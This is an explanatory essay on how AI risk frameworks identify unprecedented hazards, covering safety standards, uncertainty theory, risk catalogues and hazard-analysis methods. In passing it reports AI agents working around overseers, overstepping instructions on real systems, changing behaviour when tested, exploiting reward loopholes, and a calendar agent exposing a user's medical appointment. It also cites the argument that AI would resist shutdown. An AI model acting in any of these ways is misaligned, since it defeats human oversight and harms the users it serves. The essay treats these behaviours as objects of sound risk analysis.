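# How AI risk frameworks anticipate hazards that have no precedent

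## Hazards, harms and the role of past events in risk management

Risk management is the practice of working out what could go wrong with a product or activity, how likely and severe the harm would be, and what to do about it. Engineers, doctors, insurers and regulators developed most of its methods by studying past events such as crashes, poisonings and fires. These methods are harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the harms that researchers and governments fear most have never happened, and there may be others that no one has thought of yet. AI risk frameworks, which are organised sets of rules for finding and handling risks, therefore need other methods for deciding what to look for and how much protection is enough.

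Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, which learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then carry out many different tasks, from translation to programming. Older "narrow" systems did one job, such as reading number plates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Several frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models. An AI agent plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. For example, when asked to repair a fault in a program, it may read the files, write new code, run it and try again.

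### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers take much of their vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. For AI, it makes sense to include damage to institutions, since large amounts of forged evidence could damage a court system without injuring anyone. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and exposure means that people, property or the environment are within the hazard's reach. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on the exposure, on how likely the hazardous event is, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event occurs.

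An example from Ziosi and colleagues illustrates these terms. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminal groups of moderate means could use AI to collect the email addresses of staff at small and medium-sized firms, write the malware and compose convincing messages to deliver it. The hazard is the model's ability to produce working malware and persuasive text. The firms are exposed because their staff open email from strangers and their files are on connected machines. The event occurs when an employee opens the attachment and the malware runs. The harm is the lost money and stolen data, and the chain from hazard to harm is called a risk pathway. The risk is the probability of such losses over a period such as a year, combined with their size. A firm with offline backups faces the same hazard and perhaps the same event, but less risk, because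 it can restore its files. AI assistance raises the risk by reducing the skill and time that each step takes, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often.

Something can be a hazard even if it has hurt no one and the harm it could cause is small. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply Guide 51 to frontier AI and ask whether a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazard only once it threatens billions of dollars of damage, the kind of threshold some writers on catastrophic risk set. Under Guide 51, the goal is a hazard from the start, and the size of the damage is part of the risk. Usage is still unsettled. Feakins and colleagues class a model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a hazardous event, while Ziosi and colleagues count capabilities among the sources of risk. Ziosi and colleagues' usage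 fits the guide better, because a capability can go unused for years.

Managers often use "risk" in a wider sense. ISO 31000, the general standard titled *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes gains as well as losses. The narrower meaning in Guide 51 is more useful when lives are at stake, so Ziosi and colleagues give that guide priority.

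### The five stages

The two standards divide risk management differently and use different names for its parts, but both fit the five-stage sequence that Ziosi and colleagues use for frontier AI.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The product's purpose, likely users and setting; legal duties; the views of people it affects | A scope, objectives, and criteria for how much risk is tolerable |
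| Identification | The scope; intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse; accident data and expert knowledge | A register of hazards, the events they could lead to, existing controls and possible consequences |
| Analysis | The register; test results; incident data; evidence on how well controls work | An estimate of likelihood and severity for each risk, with its uncertainties |
| Evaluation | The estimates and the criteria | A decision to accept the risk, study it further, reduce it or reconsider the objectives |
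| Mitigation | The risks judged too high, and the options for reducing them | A changed product or new controls, and a record of the risk that remains |

An assessor who follows Guide 51 repeats these stages, reducing a risk and estimating it again until it is tolerable. Under the guide, developers first try to design the hazard out, then add guards, and rely on instructions and warnings last, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. In the ransomware example, a developer might keep malicious code out of the training data, then add a filter that blocks requests for malware, then publish rules of use. Designing the hazard out is often impossible for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues observe that developers cannot fully remove weapons-relevant information from training data because there is too much data, so they always need guards as well.

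ISO 31000, the more general of the two documents, applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO is now drafting a third edition.

### Where past events enter

Past events inform every stage of risk management. To help identify hazards, Guide 51 directs drafters of standards to accident data, injury records, product recalls and users' experience, and suggests that they list known hazards in an annex. Even "reasonably foreseeable misuse" depends on experience, since it covers misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Engineers also keep catalogues of the known ways that parts such as valves, sensors and wires tend to fail, called failure modes, and go through a new design part by part to work out what each failure would cause.

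Analysis draws on the record for its numbers. Insurers have a simple model of large losses, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take as a starting point for AI:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, each Z is the loss from one event, and X(t) is the total loss. If events arrive at an average rate of λ per year and the average loss is E[Z], the expected loss per year is λ × E[Z]. In an invented example, an insurer with records of 20 ransomware claims a year, averaging $50,000 each, would expect to pay out $1 million a year. Both the rate and the average loss come from those records. No such records exist for a kind of event that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues also identify a more basic obstacle, which is that nobody can describe the spread of possible losses without some idea of what could go wrong.

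Carpenter and colleagues use drug safety as their contrast case. Regulators who assess a new medicine worry about liver damage, because many drugs place heavy demands on the liver. They know what liver damage is, how to detect it with laboratory tests or imaging, and how it harms patients. The only thing they don't know is the probability that a patient on a given dose of the drug will suffer it, and the trials they require usually yield enough cases to estimate that. The same holds for JAK inhibitors, a newer class of drugs that may raise the risk of cancer. Carpenter and colleagues extend the argument to the epidemic that opioid painkillers caused, arguing that researchers can measure and model it. That example is weaker, because modeling an epidemic after it has spread is different from foreseeing it.

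Medicine took more than a century to develop the standard vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count adverse events. An analyst assessing the risk that someone builds a biological weapon with AI assistance starts with much less, and must work out what the weapon would look like and how someone would release it before estimating the probability.

Aviation regulators used their accident record to set a safety criterion. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, summarises the reasoning in European guidance. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had happened about once per million flight-hours, and aircraft system failures accounted for about 10% of them. That suggests a ceiling of one serious accident per 10 million flight-hours from all system failures combined. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the last step, which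 is to assume that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and divide the allowance among them.

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The result is a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, and the figure of 100 is a round assumption. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the same limit. In a 1988 circular, the FAA traced its probability criteria to historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents.

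A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so no manufacturer can prove compliance by test flights. Engineers instead calculate the probability of failure, largely from the failure rates of components, so the method relies on past experience both to set the limit and to check designs against it. Where that experience is insufficient, the regulator drops the numerical limit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance, exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because so many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the odds. Manufacturers must instead provide particular design features or pass specific reliability demonstrations.

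Ziosi and colleagues report that UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, British safety practice is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Developers of frontier AI have no comparable accident rate to start from. They mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a stand-in for risk and often leaves out circumstances outside the model, such as who is likely to attack and how.

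### Why the record can mislead

Guide 51 warns that the absence of incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk. It also defines "safe" more narrowly than everyday usage does, as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A product can therefore meet the definition while carrying a hazard that nobody has recognised.

A long record of accidents can also mislead. In *Antifragile* (2012), excerpted in Value Investing World's *From Nassim Taleb in Antifragile* (2020), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, describes how risk managers who run stress tests treat the worst recession, war or interest rate movement on record as the worst that the future can bring. Yet each of those events was worse than anything before it, so a manager using the same method the day before would have planned for something too small. Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem,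 after the Roman poet. Sketchplanations' *The Lucretius Problem* credits Lucretius with the idea that a fool takes the tallest mountain he has seen for the tallest in the world.

Suppose a town builds its flood wall to the height of the worst flood in the past 50 years, yearly flood peaks are independent of one another, and the river does not change. Over the full 100 years, the highest flood is as likely to come in the next 50 years as in the last 50, so the wall has only an even chance of holding for the next 50. In general, after n years of records, the chance that the next m years bring a new worst flood is m/(n + m), whatever the distribution of flood heights. The formula doesn't show how far the new flood will exceed the old one. If the river is becoming more prone to severe floods, the chance of a new worst flood is higher than the formula gives.

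The magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan in March 2011 was the largest ever to hit the country. The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had planned for a big earthquake and a moderately sized tsunami, but three reactors melted down. *The Uncertainty of Risk*, a Bookforum review of Taleb's book, accepts that nobody could have predicted the size of the earthquake the day before, but argues that the meltdown was avoidable because the sea walls were too short and the backup generators stood where they were likely to flood. The distinction between predicting an event and preventing its harm matters for hazards without precedent, since generators on higher ground would have helped against a range of floods, including ones that nobody had forecast.

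Past events are a limited guide to AI risk, partly because the risk may be changing. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the worst harms from AI may grow over time, or that very bad outcomes short of the worst may become more likely as those who cause them learn. Databases of AI incidents exist, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that many rely on voluntary reports, which favour cases that attract publicity. Safeguards are also new, and some have no sustained record of use, so it is hard to predict from past performance how often they will fail. Some developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with their own previous model or a competitor's, so the total risk can keep rising unnoticed because each addition looks small.

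ISO 31000 includes future expectations in its list of inputs to risk management, alongside historical and current information, and organisations that follow it should consider "indicators of emerging risks". For highly uncertain events with severe consequences, however, the standard offers little beyond advice to combine several techniques.

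## What makes an AI hazard unprecedented

A hazard is unprecedented when its source, its path to harm or its scale has no adequate parallel in past events. For risk management, a parallel is adequate if it is close enough for old records to give a useful estimate of the risk and for old safeguards to work. The definition needs this standard because nearly every new hazard resembles an old one in some respect. For example, a cloned voice on the telephone is like a human impersonator, and an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is like a disobedient employee.

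### Four tests of novelty

A hazard can be new in its source, its path to harm, its scale or speed, or the people and things exposed to it, so an assessor can check for each of these four kinds of novelty.

1. Is the source new? An AI agent at work on other people's computers has few close relatives among earlier products, most of which did nothing until someone operated them.
2. Is the path new, even if the source is old? Chemists have known of nerve agents since the 1930s. In 2022, as Carpenter and colleagues recount, researchers reported that MegaSyn, an AI model for drug discovery, had produced a range of toxic compounds that included the nerve agent VX.
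3. Is the scale or speed new? The 2011 earthquake off Japan had a familiar source but an unprecedented size.
4. Is the victim or the setting new? "AI companion" apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, have tens of millions of users. A small share of them show signs of growing loneliness, and regulators have little experience of products that people treat as friends.

A hazard may be new in one respect and familiar in the rest. Identifying what is new helps an assessor decide which parts of the historical record still apply. If only the method of making a nerve agent is new, doctors' knowledge of how the agent injures people remains valid, but the history of who has made one is a poor guide to who might make one next.

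A hazard can be unprecedented whether or not its harm lies in the future. Insurers can estimate next year's ransomware attacks from past claims, while the Japanese earthquake was unprecedented when it struck. Each such event becomes a precedent for later ones, so a hazard is unprecedented only relative to the records that exist at a given date. A framework with a single category for "future risks" would mix well-understood dangers with ones that nobody can measure, and would leave out new kinds of harm that have already begun.

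### Two definitions of emerging risk

Organisations that look out for new dangers usually call them emerging risks, but they do not all define the term the same way. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in the European Union's food supply, still uses the definition that its Scientific Committee wrote in 2007. Under that definition, as given in EFSA's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning*, a risk emerges when scientists identify a new hazard to which people, animals or plants could be significantly exposed, or when exposure or susceptibility to a known hazard rises unexpectedly.

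The definition's "newly identified" hazard may be an old one that nobody had noticed. Wageningen University & Research's *Emerging Risks and Case Studies* gives food examples of several kinds. The colouring Red 2G was already in use when EFSA re-examined it in the light of better science. Sudan Red dye began to appear in products that had not contained it before. *Salmonella* is a re-emerging risk. Wageningen gives acrylamide as an example of a substance that was always present but became a risk as consumers' exposure grew. That example is debatable, because acrylamide forms when starchy food is fried or baked, and people had eaten it for generations before chemists detected it there in 2002, so it was mainly knowledge of the substance that changed.

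EFSA classes few issues as emerging risks. In 2024 it collected 65 emerging issues, examined 38 of them further and classed seven as emerging risks. For 2025, EFSA (2026) reported four.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines emerging risks as those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Some of these risks, such as AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks, have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2026 edition leaves out to concentrate on areas where the evidence is thinnest.

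EFSA's definition depends on a change in hazard, exposure or susceptibility, while the AI definition depends on how advanced the technology is. Suppose a model well behind the frontier spreads unexpectedly to every small bank in a country. A regulator using EFSA's approach would record an emerging risk because exposure to a known hazard has risen, but one who looked only at the frontier could miss it. Neither definition requires a hazard to be unprecedented, and both cover many hazards that have precedents.

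### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into three states of knowledge: those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined, for which the researchers use a Latin phrase meaning "God alone knows". Events can move only from unimagined to imagined or observed, and from imagined to observed. Human flight, for example, was imagined long before anyone observed it.

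An imagined event can be described in great detail. For a US government programme on terrorism insurance, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day and the direction of the wind. No such attack has taken place in any city.

If every possible event has some chance of happening, all of them will eventually happen, but probably not within any useful period. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want analysts to deliberately invent scenarios to identify events no one has yet imagined, and they model this process mathematically. They quote earlier AI researchers who called it difficult to anticipate all the plausible pathways to extreme risk, but they consider it impossible.

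Their model assumes that nobody forgets an observed event and that people record imagined ones in enough detail for others to use. Real organisations fall short of this. A hazard that one research group has described in print may be missing from a developer's safety framework, which makes it unlisted even though someone has imagined it. Developers can find unlisted hazards by reading more widely and consulting more people, but somebody has to think of an unimagined hazard before anyone can list it.

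### Knightian and radical uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction between chances that people can measure and chances that they cannot. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) reserves the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of burning down in a year. The insurer expects 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 fires a year, and in the great majority of years the number will fall between 11 and 29. The insurer's total bill is therefore fairly steady, even though no owner knows whose house will burn.

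"Uncertainty", in Knight's sense, arises when a situation is too unusual for anyone to form a group of similar cases. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can estimate the outcome, and even judge how reliable the estimate is, but there are too few similar decisions to turn that judgment into a measured probability. Carpenter and colleagues summarise Knightian uncertainty as a condition in which analysts can list the events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Knight also allowed, in a single sentence, for more extreme occurrences, so "revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

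In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King put more emphasis on what people fail to foresee. They replace Knight's distinction with one between resolvable and radical uncertainty. A person can resolve uncertainty about the capital of Pennsylvania by looking it up, and about a roulette wheel by using its known odds. Neither method resolves radical uncertainty, and people facing it often do not even know what kinds of things might happen.

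Carpenter and colleagues apply the term to frontier AI because nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. Kay and King use it more broadly, and are mainly interested in the many cases between unlikely events with known odds and events that nobody could imagine. They give Covid-19 as a classic example. Experts knew that pandemics were likely, but they did not know enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Much of the concern about AI is similar, since people have described AI-assisted attacks in general terms but cannot specify the one that will occur.

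It is tempting to match the three states of knowledge to three kinds of uncertainty, so that observed events have probabilities, imagined events have none and unimagined events are radically uncertain. The match is only rough. A gambler who bets on red at a European roulette wheel loses with probability 19/37, so the chance of losing the next 30 spins is

(19/37)³⁰ ≈ 1 in 480 million.

Anyone can calculate the probability of a streak that no casino has ever recorded. In the article *Radical uncertainty*, Kay stresses the difference between improbable events from a known distribution and extreme events that no one had imagined. Conversely, an event may have happened once, in unusual circumstances, but one instance is too few to give a reliable rate.

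Knight's argument also implies that novelty is a matter of degree. Even the groups insurers use are never perfectly uniform, because no two houses are exactly alike. But "nothing in the universe of experience is absolutely unique", so an analyst can always find similar cases by accepting a looser idea of similarity. Real hazards therefore lie somewhere between fully known and wholly unprecedented. The closer a hazard is to being unprecedented, the looser the comparisons become and the less trust the estimates drawn from them deserve.

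### The dispute over whether AI risks are new in kind

In 2021 the US Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a voluntary risk framework for AI. *Response to "Request for Information"* (2021), by the university researchers Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci, advised NIST not to start afresh and proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks are extensions of the risks of other digital technologies. In law, a court accepts a rebuttable presumption as true until somebody produces sufficient evidence against it.

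Grotto and colleagues proposed that when AI exposes a weakness in existing laws and standards, regulators should first try to repair those rules for all digital technology. They should write new ones only if the repair proves "intractable", and should keep even those consistent with the rest. A failed attempt at reform would therefore rebut the presumption, and nobody has to wait for an accident to get that evidence. Grotto and colleagues suggested that it might turn up where divided ownership of data and algorithms complicates liability, where customers and vendors become hard to tell apart, and where AI decisions are difficult to explain. They thought that job losses, automated warfare and threats to privacy were more likely to be old risks that AI made larger.

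Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), based on an interview with Grotto, gives examples of AI risks with and without clear precedents. Credit scoring raised concerns about bias long before it used AI, and courts could adapt their existing liability rules for automated systems to self-driving cars. Computer security practices are harder to apply to AI. Engineers normally catalogue a program's flaws, rate their severity and issue patches. In an AI model, the weakness may lie in how the model learned its task. Slightly distorted data can then trick it, and there may be no separate flaw to patch.

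Grotto and colleagues wrote more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, but institutions still follow much the same approach. NIST has since asked for comments on how to secure AI agents, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. Many companies wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities, with limited permissions that an operator can cancel at machine speed. The telecoms company Ericsson called agents "new insiders". The respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity standard is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The presumption has held up so far on this point, because they proposed to extend an existing standard rather than discard it.

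More recently, the Federation of American Scientists made the case for continuity in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026). After 18 months of work with experts on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, it concluded that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk" but changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing ones. The word "simply" also allows for some new risks.

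The organisation's longer study, *Converging Risks* (2026), treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, a formula common in national security. If AI only makes attackers more capable, defences weaker or damage greater, the formula still works, with higher values. The study also considers AI systems that escape human oversight and become threats themselves. The vulnerability, weak oversight, would then have produced the threat, so an analyst could no longer assess the two separately. A risk that doesn't fit the formula for this reason can reasonably be called new in kind.

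*Converging Risks* traces much of the disagreement to the past cases people compare AI with. Those who see AI as a "normal technology" compare it with steam and electricity, and emphasize slow adoption and failures in real workplaces. Those who expect it to become an autonomous power compare it with biological evolution, unfamiliar forms of intelligence or pandemics. They rely on the rapid growth of capabilities and on the theoretical argument that a system with almost any ambitious goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Some add that the worst harms could arrive before direct evidence does, so a lack of incidents would not reassure them.

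Carpenter and colleagues make the strongest claim for novelty, calling frontier AI a "qualitatively different challenge" because many potential harms have neither happened nor been meaningfully imagined. Their test is whether analysts can list what might go wrong. They concede that any technology could in theory fail in infinitely many ways, but say that in established fields the list is usually manageable in practice. Their claim would be weaker if new AI incidents kept falling into categories that analysts had already listed. Their own examples of catastrophe are all familiar kinds of disaster: disrupted transport, failed power grids, engineered pathogens and military escalation. These examples don't refute the claim, since nobody can give an example of an event that nobody has imagined, but they show why it is hard to test.

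Ziosi and colleagues argue that frontier AI both amplifies existing risks and brings qualitatively new challenges. They focus more on how risk is managed than on the hazards themselves, and they separate problems that strain established frameworks from those where organisations have failed to apply an agreed method. They list ten open problems for the planning stage, five in each group. They put identifying events with no historical precedent in the first group and neglecting foreseeable misuse in the second. This is close to the sorting Grotto and colleagues asked for, because only problems in the first group could rebut their presumption.

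Part of the dispute is about words. The Federation of American Scientists counts greater speed and scale as continuity, but a large enough increase in either can defeat a safeguard. If a bank's staff can check 50 suspicious transfers a day and AI-assisted fraud raises the number to 5,000, each fraud is familiar but the check no longer works. The presumption is a sensible starting point because it keeps regulators from discarding rules that still work. Its weakness is that Grotto and colleagues give no threshold for "intractable", so someone determined to keep an old rule can always stretch it a little further, just as Knight's analyst can always find a looser comparison. A better sign of novelty is that existing estimates and safeguards stop working, whatever the hazard is called.

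### Four cases

The four tests give different answers for four hazards that often appear in discussions of AI risk.

| Case | Source | Path | Scale or speed | Victim or setting | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI voice fraud | Old: impersonators | Partly new: a copied voice that the victim recognises | New: many convincing calls at low cost | Mostly old | Observed |
| Many firms failing at once on one model | Partly new: a general-purpose model in many roles | Mostly old: a shared supplier fails | Possibly new | Partly new: work that people used to do separately | Observed for other software; imagined for AI on a large scale |
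| A novice helped towards a biological weapon | Old: pathogens and would-be attackers | New: a model supplies missing expertise | New: more people able to try | Old | Imagined |
| An agent outside its operator's control | New: software that pursues goals of its own accord | New: the system works around its overseers | Possibly new | Partly new: oversight itself comes under attack | Lesser forms observed; lasting loss of control imagined |

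Voice fraud is nearest the known end of the scale. Police and banks understand the motive, the usual stories and the ways that criminals move money. Recognising a relative's or manager's voice no longer proves who is calling, but the old safeguard of ringing back on a known number still works. Even an observed hazard, however, can lack a reliable probability. Bengio and colleagues find that harms from AI-generated scams are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

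Simultaneous failures among firms that share a model have precedents outside AI, including the faulty security update that disabled computers around the world in July 2024. The pattern is not limited to computing, since EFSA lists supply chain concentration among the drivers of emerging food risks. Past records are less useful for estimating the size of the loss. The insurer in the house-fire example could rely on a steady total because the fires were independent, whereas firms that share a model may all suffer losses on the same day. Ziosi and colleagues add that there is no standard way to list an AI system's dependencies, so an insurer may not know which of its customers share a model. A model can also keep running while giving plausible wrong answers, which is harder to notice than a crash.

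With biological weapons, the hazard from AI is new mainly in how attackers could gain the ability to make them. Terrorists have tried to make such weapons before, and Carpenter and colleagues describe AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky's argument that few people both know how to make one and want to use one. An AI model could give the necessary skills to people who want to use one but don't know how to make it. Risk estimates based on past failed plots would then be too low, because many of those plots failed for lack of expertise that a model might supply.

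The evidence on whether language models help people carry out biological attacks has changed. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model, now several generations old, made little appreciable difference to their plans. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new releases because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is weaker evidence than showing that the models do help, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to tell how much material obstacles still hold attackers back. This hazard fits Knight's description of uncertainty well, since analysts can describe the event but have no group of similar cases from which to calculate its probability.

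Of these hazards, an agent outside its operator's control has the least precedent, though partial precedents exist. Computer worms spread without further instructions from their makers, and employers have long limited what a single insider can do, which is why Ericsson's comparison is useful for setting permissions. Neither precedent covers a system that can devise new plans and change its behaviour when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. AI has advanced considerably since then, and agents have overstepped their instructions on real computer systems, though their operators were able to stop them. Assessors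 can learn something from those episodes about how agents get past restrictions, but not how often an operator would fail to stop an agent or how much damage would follow.

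## Methods for finding hazards that nobody has listed

Assessors have to notice a hazard and record it before they can estimate or reduce its risk. Feakins and colleagues observe that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify. To find hazards, assessors can read published work, study incidents, analyse the system on paper or experiment with it. Reading can reveal only hazards that someone has already imagined but not listed. Analysis and experiment can also reveal hazards that nobody has imagined, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

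### Catalogues of published risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue of risks taken from other people's lists. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched databases of journal articles and preprints in April 2024, then followed citations and consulted experts, which gave them 17,288 distinct records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learns which records are relevant, and left the rest as unlikely to be useful. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested 122 more, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74.

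The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and sorted them by cause and by type of hazard or harm. The first scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The second has seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from unfair discrimination to conflict between AI agents. The team could place 87% of the entries in the second scheme. The rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk.

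The MIT AI Risk Repository has more than doubled since its release, from about 770 entries in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025 (*Repository Update*, 2025). In June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) still cited a total of 1,725.

The catalogue is mainly useful to developers for finding hazards that their own lists leave out. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% of frameworks mention risks from interacting AI agents. Checking a list against the subdomains takes little effort and will probably reveal gaps.

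A catalogue of published risks cannot contain an unpublished one, and even published hazards can take a long time to be added. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that cover only one category of risk or one sector, as well as documents not in English. These rules are sensible for a general classification, but they exclude a paper that warns of one new hazard, so the hazard is not added until someone includes it in a broader framework.

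Broad categories can also hide what is new about a hazard. The subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" could cover almost any malfunction, so an assessor who files a strange new failure there may never ask what was strange about it. Later studies also reuse the list. Saeri and colleagues, for example, asked 272 experts to rate the risks in those 24 subdomains. One subdomain, the welfare of AI systems, did not fit the scoring table because none of the table's ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning by the researchers Koessler and Schuett that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness.

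### Incident databases

Incident databases record what has gone wrong. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, while the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on news coverage. An assessor can search them for systems similar to the one under review and find events that could happen again.

Incident reports can also add hazards to a catalogue. Two of the frameworks that the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025 came from such reports, one from 499 generative AI failures and the other from 135 chatbot incidents. The Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that shows each subdomain's risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. An incident that fits none of the subdomains would be good evidence of an unlisted hazard. A subdomain with no incidents is harder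 to interpret, because the harm may never have happened or may have gone unreported.

Publicity can greatly distort which cases reach a database. In an invented example, AI hiring tools wrongly reject 10,000 applicants in a year, but only one case in 1,000 reaches the database because few applicants learn that software was involved. Self-driving cars have 50 crashes, and four in five reach the database. The database holds 10 wrongful rejections and 40 crashes, so the rejections look a quarter as common as the crashes when they were 200 times as common. Collecting more reports does not help unless the chance of being reported becomes more even across types of case.

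Incident databases seldom include strange behaviour that harms nobody. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes from researchers whose systems surprised them, often by exploiting a loophole in the signal meant to reward good performance. Its case studies suggest that today's large models still have this problem and can make it worse. Anecdotes don't show how often a behaviour occurs, but an assessor identifying hazards only needs to know that it is possible.

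### Structured analysis

Engineers also need to find hazards in systems that have no accident record, and they use structured analysis to do so. Ziosi and colleagues describe several of the established techniques, and the table also includes system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

| Method | What the analyst starts with | What the analyst does | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A design and its intended behaviour | Applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step | The system has no fixed intended behaviour |
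| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | An outline of the system and a group of people who know it | Asks "what if" questions about timing, amounts and so on | The group lacks relevant experience |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts | Works out how each part could fail and what would follow | The parts all work, but their combination is dangerous |
| Fishbone analysis | An event to avoid | Works backwards to possible causes, drawn as the bones of a fish | Nobody has imagined the event, or its causes feed back on one another |
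| STPA | Losses to avoid and a diagram of who controls what | Looks for instructions and actions that would be unsafe in context | The analyst leaves out a loss or draws the system's boundary too tightly |

To see how guidewords work, suppose a company has an AI agent that buys printer paper. When stock falls below 10 boxes, the agent orders 40 from an approved supplier at $40 a box, or $1,600 in total, and pays the invoice. A rule blocks any order above $2,000. The analyst writes down this intended behavior, then applies one guideword at a time and asks what could cause each deviation from it.

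| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent orders nothing | The stock file has stopped updating | The office runs out of paper | An alert when the file is a day old |
| More | The agent places ten orders | The supplier's website times out and the agent keeps trying | The company spends $16,000, with every order under the limit | A daily spending limit |
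| As well as | The agent also agrees to monthly deliveries | The website ties a discount to a subscription | The company has a contract that nobody chose | A block on accepting new terms |
| Other than | The agent pays a fraudster | An email gives false bank details for the supplier | The company loses $1,600 | A phone call to confirm any change of details |
| Early | The agent pays before delivery | The invoice arrives before the goods | The company may lose its money if the supplier fails | Payment only against a delivery note |

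The "more" row is the most useful because it reveals a gap in the $2,000 rule, which seemed to have dealt with overspending. The analyst found this gap without any record of past accidents. However, the guideword supplied only the deviation, and someone still had to think of the repeated orders.

The method also needs an intention precise enough for analysts to identify deviations from it. If a manager tells the same agent to "sort out the office move", the table no longer describes its job. *ARGOS* (2026) makes a similar objection about robots. Existing methods take a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", and look up the risks of each one, but a robot that follows open-ended instructions can combine functions in ways that no list covers.

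*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses guidewords to test the people who approve a system. They have 90 minutes, without automated help, to examine the system using words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" and raise objections missing from the safety record. In another exercise, they look for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. The planted errors give a rough measure of what a reviewer overlooks, which an ordinary review does not.

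#### Hazards between working parts

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. Its user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, mentioning the appointment as the reason. The calendar and the email tool both worked correctly, so examining the parts one by one would not have revealed the hazard.

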